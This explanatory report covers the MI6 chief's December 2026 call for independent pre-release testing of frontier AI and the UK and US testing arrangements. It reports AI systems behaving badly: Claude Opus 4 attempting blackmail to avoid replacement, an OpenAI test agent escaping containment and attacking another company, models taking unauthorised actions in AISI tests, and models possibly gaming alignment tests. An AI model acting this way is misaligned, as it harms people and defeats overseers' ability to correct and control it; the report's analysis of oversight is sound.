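# The MI6 chief's request that AI developers allow testing before release (December 2026)

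## Who is Blaise Metreweli, and why was she speaking about AI?

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a speech in Qatar. She asked AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, Lin (2026) reported in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. People in her position rarely speak in public. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*, these were only her second public remarks as chief, and much of the speech dealt with AI.

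### The service and its chief

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) is usually called MI6. Its officers work mainly abroad and under cover. They recruit people with access to secrets, whom the service calls agents, and pass what they learn to the British government. Its sister organisation MI5 deals with threats inside Britain. Another, GCHQ, intercepts communications and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises the country on defending its computers. MI6 has no authority over AI developers, so its chief can only warn them or make requests.

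Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, described a career of nearly three decades, most of it operational. She studied anthropology, and later psychology and AI. She ran agents in hostile territory, led operations in war zones and spent a period at MI5. Immediately before becoming chief, she was "Q", the head of the service's technology and innovation. She described that job as turning emerging technologies "from threats to opportunities".

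The government named Metreweli as chief in June 2025, and she took over that autumn, a little over a year before she spoke in Qatar. She is the first woman to lead MI6, as Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) noted. Her background gives her more standing on AI than most heads of spy agencies would have, but that standing comes from using the technology and watching adversaries use it. She has not built or tested frontier models for a living.

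### Models, release and testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data. Releasing a model means letting the public use it, which a developer can do in two different ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers send questions over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and use it however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) explained in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. They can also alter it. If researchers later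 find that the model can do something dangerous, the developer may release a corrected version, but Lin pointed out that people who have the earlier one can keep using it.

Pre-release testing means that people outside the developer examine a model before the public can use it. The term in official papers is often "pre-deployment testing." Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. An independent tester is one that does not answer to the developer. It may be a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), or a private one, such as the American nonprofit METR.

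### The speech in Doha

The Doha Forum is an annual policy conference in the Qatari capital. Doha Forum (2026) advertised its 24th edition as two days of keynotes, panel discussions and expert roundtables, with a third day of partner-led events on 7 December. The theme was "redefining global trust", and Metreweli (2026) fitted her argument to it in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*. She described three connected forces, which she called conflict, tech and trust.

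She counted more than 65 conflicts involving states in the previous year and argued that each was harder to settle because they overlapped. She said that technology, despite its promise, was making every threat faster and larger. Trust was eroding between and within countries, she said, partly because technology "makes deception cheap". Much of the speech was about particular wars and adversaries, including Ukraine, Russia and Iran.

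Metreweli first discussed AI as something that makes conflict between states more dangerous. States now commit many hostile acts that fall short of war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks, and there are no settled rules for responding to them. A government may therefore misread another's actions and overreact. Metreweli warned that if one adds easily obtained autonomous tools "trained in this time of tension", then "we may face unprecedented danger". Here she was worried about people and governments using new tools while under strain. She raised her worry about AI that nobody controls later in the speech.

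That second worry is largely new for her. In her first speech, on 15 December 2025, she grouped AI with biotechnology and quantum computing, and she described harms that people would cause with it: drones on the battlefield, disinformation, and new weapons that grow out of medical discoveries. She said control over these technologies was passing from states to corporations and sometimes to individuals. She also talked about MI6's own plans, which included officers "as fluent in Python" (a programming language) as in foreign languages. She came closest to the later theme when she said that some algorithms were becoming as powerful as states. But she said the great question of the century was who would guide powerful technologies most wisely, which assumes that somebody will be able to guide them. She asked nothing of AI developers and did not mention testing.

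A year later she no longer took that for granted. She told the forum that the world needed mechanisms to keep AI's capabilities from surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

### The risks she named

Metreweli based her warnings on what MI6 can see. She said the service adopted AI early and studies how states and rogue actors use and abuse it. MI6 also works with American partners and AI developers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She said this gave MI6 "an unusual and privileged view of both the promise and the peril". Outsiders cannot check what MI6 sees, so it matters which of her warnings public evidence supports.

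The most immediate one concerned software. Nearly all programs contain flaws, and some of these let intruders in. When someone finds such a flaw, the maker has to write a correction, called a patch, and every organisation that runs the program has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. AI systems now find flaws quickly and in large numbers. Metreweli described recent weeks in which "defenders race to patch vulnerabilities discovered by AI" before attackers can exploit them, Al-Monitor reported. She told the forum to expect "broad, complex cyber disruption" and urged states, businesses and individuals to follow their national cybersecurity guidance.

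Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had just described the problem a little differently. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that these attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Both accounts can be true, because AI can find new flaws and also help attackers make better use of old ones. But they call for different remedies. Basic security measures deal with much of the problem the NCSC described, whereas one would want to know before a model's release if it can find thousands of unknown flaws.

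She then described "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" that MI6 and its partners are tracking. AI might speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or access to them. It might also help people attack critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, or defeat the cryptography that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. In the passages that The Jerusalem Post and Al-Monitor carried, she did not say that anyone had yet built a chemical, biological or autonomous weapon with AI's help.

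Her last risk was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human direction. Lin explained that if an AI system helps build a more capable successor, that successor can help build a better one still, and the people overseeing the process may struggle to keep up. Metreweli called this "imminent". She cannot prove that in public, but people inside the industry have been saying much the same. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching how to train models, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), said that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the odds that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in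 ten, a personal estimate that nobody has a method for checking. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Lin also recounted the best-known experimental evidence that a model may resist human decisions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Because Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the last resort, the result can't be used to estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use. It does show that a model can attempt blackmail without being asked to, which is better learned from a test.

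### The week before the speech

Two pieces of news had put these risks on front pages in the days before Metreweli spoke. One was a cyberattack on Thursday 26 November on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits and spends more than any other government department. Martin reported that officials took its online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution, though payments continued. Some services were still offline when Metreweli spoke nine days later.

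The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated an attack with AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street was more careful that day, saying the speed and nature "suggested" AI. The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, told the House of Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI. According to Martin, as of 1 December the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, and Burnham had not explained whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself. The department had found no evidence that the attackers took customers' data.

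The public case that AI played a part in the attack is an inference from how fast the attack moved. That inference may well be sound, but it doesn't help much in judging Metreweli's request. Nobody has said publicly which model the attackers used, if they used one, so there is no way to know whether a test before release would have caught the danger.

Burnham told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point," and cited a warning from AISI that AI could advance faster than humans can control it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*. He wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the same week, King Charles III gathered industry executives to unveil principles for responsible AI development. Metreweli was therefore adding to a British campaign already under way, which MI5 had joined in October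 by opening a centre to assess threats from AI.

The other piece of news came from Washington. On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advised everyone who owns, operates or supplies National Security Systems, the computer systems that handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). Much of today's encryption depends on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve some of these, so post-quantum methods use other problems that should be too hard for both kinds of machine. No such quantum computer exists yet, but the move is urgent because adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read later, as Chan (2026) noted in *Tech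 companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

The part AI played was new. Frontier developers had privately told the US government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems", according to the NSA release quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). Sabin and Olson (2026) reported in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, then joined the call for an immediate upgrade.

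Tangermann's headline goes further than the NSA's statement. The NSA spoke of discoveries that affect "some" systems, and as of 3 December no AI company had publicly announced that it could break a standard such as RSA, which protects a great deal of internet traffic. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat, although researchers expected the attacks to improve. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced possible limitations in the post-quantum defences planned as replacements. Otto therefore emphasised "agility", the ability to replace an algorithm quickly when somebody finds a flaw in it. According to the NSA, the developers brought their discoveries to the government themselves, so they presumably decided when to come forward and how much to tell.

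## What did she ask AI developers to do?

Metreweli asked developers to give up some of that discretion. According to Lin, she asked them to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, put defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and keep a human at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy. Reporters paraphrased most of this, and their versions differ in ways that would matter to a developer trying to comply.

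### The wording

Lin quotes Metreweli's phrase "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", which covers American and Chinese developers but names no company and sets no threshold of size or capability. Lin's paraphrase, "the most advanced models", would limit the request to frontier models. AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, says she asked for tests of advanced systems and also of open-weight models. Read literally, that could include a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop. Metreweli more likely meant Lin's narrower version, because the dangers she described come mainly from the strongest models.

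Reporters also disagree about what she asked developers to open. Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release*, says it was "their models". The Associated Press wrote that she urged developers to open "their labs and technologies". Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* has nearly the same sentence, but the article follows the Associated Press so closely throughout that it is hardly independent evidence. Outsiders can test a model by giving it questions and tasks and studying what it does. If a developer opened its lab, they could also see how it trains and guards its models, and how its own staff use the ones it has not released.

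In both Lin's and Constantin's versions, the testers should be "independent". Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) called them "outside testers", which is a weaker condition because a contractor whom the developer can dismiss for an unwelcome finding is an outsider but not independent.

Lin and Constantin both gave the timing as "before release", and Europeans TODAY explained that developers can still fix problems at that stage. Release is easy to identify, but some dangers arise earlier. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its autonomous agents, still under test, had broken out of a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. An outside check just before release would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI has since said that it will let outside groups assess models during training, though it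 named no partner and set no terms of access, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

Internal use is a bigger gap, because a developer can use a model to build its successor without releasing it, and Metreweli warned about recursive self-improvement. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. On average, the models available to most Anthropic employees were more capable than those available to the public.

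Three days before the Doha speech, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed almost the opposite of what Metreweli emphasised. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) wanted the public to have the model during that time. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarised his reasoning as being that public release is less risky than using the model to build its successor, since a developer that can't stop the public from misusing a model certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

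That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. A model that would help a stranger make a pathogen may be unsafe to release but still fairly safe for vetted staff to use. If the worry is that the model itself will deceive or resist people, keeping it inside the company is much less reassuring. A developer could satisfy both Metreweli and Patel by having outsiders test a model, then releasing it, and only then using it to build a successor. But if a developer never releases its best model, a promise to allow testing "before release" never takes effect. The Associated Press' wording could cover that case because it mentions labs, but Constantin's would not.

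### Her argument

Put together from the passages that Lin and the Associated Press quoted, her case for testing runs roughly as follows:

1. "Released models cannot be recalled."
2. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere."
3. Regulation "will lag the exponential development of this technology".
4. Therefore developers should let independent testers examine their models before release, without waiting for a law.

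The last step takes some interpretation. Metreweli said that Burnham and the King both recognised that regulation would lag, and she called for action on the threats before any law forces it, guided by moral principles that can adapt. She did not mention testing in that sentence, but it is natural to apply it to developers, since they are the ones a testing law would compel.

Her argument also assumes, though she didn't say so, that tests find dangers in time and that developers act on the results. Otherwise, the fact that nobody can recall a released model would be a reason to withhold it rather than test it.

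Her claim about recall is right for open-weight models. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, said in August that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, Lin reported. Alibaba cannot find and delete all those copies.

For models that stay on a company's servers, the claim is too strong. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from offering its two most capable models to foreigners, wherever they lived, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models, according to a press release from the University of Surrey. Brinton also mentions that Anthropic had rolled back its Fable model for a period this year.

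Metreweli called release "a one-way door". This is only partly true of models that a company can switch off, but her argument still holds because the company can't undo what people have already done with them. Someone who has used a model to compile a list of unknown software flaws keeps the list after the model has gone. Withdrawal also hurts people who have come to rely on the model. The paper that the University of Surrey was publicising recommends that countries put the loss of access to frontier AI on their national risk registers, and that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. If withdrawing a model is disruptive enough to need such precautions, developers have a good reason to look for problems before anyone depends on it.

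The June episode supports her claim that a model released anywhere can be a risk everywhere, because even a company that controlled its own servers could not quickly confine its models to one country. But if one untested model can endanger everyone, a purely voluntary arrangement looks weak, since it leaves everyone exposed to models from developers that decline. Testing most frontier models would still reduce the risk, especially if the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the developers that agree.

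Her prediction that regulation will lag is plausible for carefully designed rules about testing. Governments can act faster with blunt measures, as the Commerce Department did when it imposed its licence requirement, a restriction on foreigners that ended up cutting off Americans too. Slow regulation gives developers a reason to start testing early, but they may stop when a rival is about to release a better model, and the argument for compulsory testing starts from that risk.

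### Defenders and human decisions

Her request about defenders follows from the race to patch flaws that she described earlier in the speech. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Lin wrote that the MI6 chief wanted developers to "prioritize defenders" when a model has serious offensive capabilities, which suggests that the people who protect computer systems should have the model, or at least its findings, before attackers do. Europeans TODAY reported that she asked for "more help" for defenders, which might mean only money or free tools.

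A head start has to be long enough for defenders to patch the flaws the model finds. If a developer only withholds a dangerous model, those flaws remain in everyone's software. Anthropic, for example, said its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release, Fortune reported. Withholding the model keeps it from attackers, but defenders benefit only if they can use it or learn what it found. The developer of an open-weight model has to give defenders their head start before publishing the weights. In either case the developer must know in advance that the model has offensive capabilities, so this request depends partly on the one about testing.

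Reports differ on what she asked for regarding human decisions. Lin and the Associated Press wrote of keeping humans involved when decisions are made. Europeans TODAY wrote that people, not software, should answer for high-stakes decisions. AiSeek included both ideas. Either can exist without the other. An official may be answerable for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day without consulting anyone, and a clerk may approve each decision without understanding it.

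Developers can meet only part of this request. They can build in a step where a person must approve an action, and they can make the system's reasons easier to inspect. But the army, bank or hospital that uses the product usually decides whether to keep that step and who takes the blame. Developers make these decisions themselves in their own research, including how much of the work on a new model to give to an existing model.

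### The 0.004% figure

Metreweli also told the forum that AISI, the British government's testing body, gets 0.004% of global AI spending, Constantin reported. AiSeek gave the amounts behind the percentage as £80 million a year for AISI and more than £2 trillion a year for AI worldwide. It is unclear whether she gave those two amounts herself or a newspaper supplied them. The arithmetic is correct:

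£80,000,000 ÷ £2,000,000,000,000 = 0.00004 = 0.004%

AISI gets about £1 for every £25,000 the world spends on AI, or slightly less, since the worldwide total is "over" £2 trillion.

The comparison vividly shows how small one public testing body is beside the industry it examines, but it is a poor measure of whether that body has enough money. It compares one country's institute with worldwide spending and leaves out what other governments, private testers and the developers themselves spend on testing. The need for tests also doesn't grow in proportion to spending. A company may spend billions on data centres to serve the same model to more customers, which doesn't require testing the model again.

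AISI had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models by the end of 2025, which the percentage doesn't reflect. Even with ten times as much government funding, its share would be only 0.04%. It would be more useful to know how many frontier models developers release in a year, how many weeks a thorough test takes, and how many people can do one. Those numbers would show whether testers could test all the models if every developer agreed to Metreweli's request.

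### What she left open

In press accounts of the speech, Metreweli mentioned AISI's funding but did not say who the testers should be or ask developers to use AISI in particular. A developer could therefore choose a government institute, a nonprofit or a commercial firm, any of which might be independent of the developer but have ties to someone else.

She did not specify how much access testers should get, and developers already differ on this. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to Lin. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can make it withhold some information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built.

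OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these voluntary agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Metreweli set no standard of access, so OpenAI could meet her request without keeping that pledge.

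The reports don't mention a minimum time for a test. Testers will learn less about a model in three days than in three months, but both would count as testing before release. It is also unclear whether developers should have a model tested again if they update it after the test.

Metreweli did not say what should happen after a bad result, or who should decide. The developer might delay the release, add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or release it anyway and publish the finding. It may also be unclear whether a result is bad. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She added that when a model does well on a developer's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them. Two competent testers could look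 at the same scores and disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

The speech creates no legal duty, and MI6 cannot penalise a developer that ignores it. The request has some political weight because Burnham also wants an international agreement to include independent checking, according to AiSeek. It is less clear that the US government shares this aim. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, responded to Metreweli's remarks at a defence conference in California on the same day, 5 December. Gulf News reported that he emphasised what AI could do for medical research and for food and water security, and said that "you just want to make sure that it's being properly directed". In that account, he neither endorsed nor rejected testing before release.

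## What testing before release does the UK already arrange?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious British body to run the tests Metreweli asked for. Leading developers already let it examine models before release, though no law requires them to. In September 2026, a request from the White House interrupted that access.

### From Bletchley Park to the Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

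In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Several governments backed a plan to test frontier models before release, as did developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. China attended the summit but did not join the testing plan. The plan was not binding, and each developer still had to agree with the testers which models to share, how early and on what terms.

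Sunak announced the new institute at the same summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its founding mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI needs to see models early to fulfil that mission, but it doesn't need the power to stop them and has never had it.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills. He argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. AISI has the experts, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, whereas the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter a mill.

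In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described this as a significant change of approach. The headline overstates the change if "safety" includes the danger of losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that year that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI has also kept studying whether models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response.

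AISI has also changed departments. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham broke up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's website still named DSIT at the end of November. Burnham also gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. These changes brought AISI closer to the prime minister shortly before it needed ministers to argue for its access in Washington. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose names are on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

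### Money, staff and limits

The Star reported in May 2026 that the government was backing AISI with £360 million, enough for four and a half years at the £80 million a year given in press accounts of Metreweli's speech. AISI's budget looks tiny beside worldwide AI spending, the comparison Metreweli made, but it is large for a government tester. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million (roughly £7.5 million) in 2026, less than a tenth as much.

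It had about 100 employees in May, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, perhaps for a developer whose models they have tested.

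Recruiting from the industry gives AISI its expertise but creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to be worth $900 billion, so selling cost him a large potential gain.

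AISI concentrates on the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. It tests a model from outside and tells the developer about the problems it finds so that the developer can fix them. Its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained and built. They publish some of their findings but share many others only with certain government agencies and companies. The public therefore can't tell from AISI's published work how many problems it has found or whether developers fixed them.

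### What the agreements promise

The British government usually records its dealings with developers in memoranda of understanding. Governments use these to set out what two parties intend to do together when they don't want to make a contract.

Anthropic's memorandum is the oldest of those discussed here. Kyle and Amodei signed it on 13 February 2025, and DSIT published it the next day. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with AI's potential to change the economy and public life. In it, the two sides express a "shared intention" to work together on the biggest opportunities and to foster responsible development and deployment.

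Anthropic's later conduct is the best guide to how much the memorandum binds the company. Nineteen months after signing it, Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI. The Cabinet Office did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other developers. Either the memorandum gave Britain no right to see that model before release, or the government did not think that right was worth asserting in public.

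OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government in July 2025, but its work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) is better evidence of the access it gives testers. That September, AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both given it "in-depth model access", including tools that the public can't use and details of their safeguards. Testers could then look for weak points in particular safeguards instead of guessing how those safeguards worked. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes both companies' work with AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary.

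DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), dated 11 December, sets out a "shared intent" to carry out Britain's plan for using AI and to prepare the country for "transformative AI". Google DeepMind also signed a research memorandum with the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested the company's models, since The Star reported that it had found major safety gaps in several models, including Google's Gemini. But a statement of intent to cooperate doesn't oblige Google DeepMind to submit the next Gemini for testing.

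Microsoft's partnership with the AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 5 May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and on how well safeguards hold up. The partners will also study how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the British work in nearly the same terms. Better methods help AISI test everyone's models, including Microsoft's, but Microsoft could help design a test without agreeing to submit each new model for it.

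As of early December 2026, no comparable British agreement was publicly known for Meta, xAI or Amazon, or for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta and xAI had both backed the testing plan at Bletchley Park three years earlier. AISI can test open-weight models after release, as it has done with the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but by then anyone can download them.

Access depends on goodwill even for the four companies with British agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

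### Which models AISI has seen

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but that total doesn't show how many were tested before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so some came early enough to matter. The share of frontier models that AISI tests before release would be a better measure of the arrangement, and several cases from 2026 give some idea of that share.

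In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings on 13 April, six days after the announcement, and reported that Mythos was significantly better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks that take many steps.

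In July, during cybersecurity tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI said the incident caused no real-world harm, and it has since strengthened its test environments.

In the first week of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Cabinet Office told the Press Association that AISI had tested the model before the public could use it. That same week, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, its most powerful model, only to selected American organisations and did not give it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*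 (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the House of Commons about the missing test. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe. In the Press Association's account, he did not explain why AISI had been left out.

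Politico reported an explanation on 24 September, which was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

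The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's quick access to Mythos in April, unless American testers had already finished with it. An American review that ends a month before release still leaves AISI time to do its own tests, but if the review ends on the day of release, AISI can test the model only after release, even though nobody has formally refused it earlier access.

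Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) listed all three among the models affected, though neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote. If AISI had not seen the models by 22 September, no later agreement could let it see them before release.

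The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied Washington for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

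Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, the time between the first newspaper report of the request and the first report of its reversal. AISI's difficulties had lasted longer, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement in the first week of September, about five weeks before the reversal. That is a long time for a tester to be unsure of its access, because frontier developers released at least four more models in September alone, including Astra.

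Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI should rely less on early access, help British testing companies grow, and do more research on subjects such as how to verify what AI agents have done. They also suggested that a body belonging to neither AI superpower could act as an honest broker. Their plan is a sensible precaution because it would leave AISI with valuable work if the US government changed its mind again. But it would not replace early access, because research on verification can't reveal what an unreleased model can do.

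### The American arrangement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted.

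These agreements are more explicit about timing than the British documents. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they let the government evaluate models both before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI can also test in classified facilities and bring in evaluators from other parts of government. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 30, which is a count of models rather than evaluations.

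The American system is also voluntary. NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements", which means CAISI can report a problem but the developer decides whether to fix it. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the US government can put pressure on these companies in ways that Britain can't. In June a licence requirement made Anthropic switch off two models, so developers have reason to take even a request from Washington seriously.

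The two institutes have worked closely for most of their history. In 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, following up commitments made at Bletchley Park, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Late that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2025 both helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards.

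Both countries gain from this. CAISI is nearer to the developers and sees models from xAI, while AISI has far more money. Two teams are also less likely than one to miss a problem. Under the White House's September request, American testers go first. This gives American defenders a head start, similar to the one Metreweli wants for defenders in general. But British hospitals and banks, which run much of the same software, would have to wait.

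### The security services' part

AISI is a research body, not an intelligence service, but it works closely with Britain's national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats. Some of its staff came from those agencies, including Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, who had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ.

AISI's clearest link is with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. On 31 March 2026 AISI published work with the centre on how defenders can use frontier AI. AISI can measure how well a new model attacks a network, and the centre can turn the results into advice for organisations that run networks, but that advice is likely to be delayed if AISI gets the model late.

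Narayan has since set up a task force to protect government systems against AI-driven attacks. Stan reported in October that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Defenders need capable models for this work, and they can learn from AISI's tests how capable an attacker's model might be.

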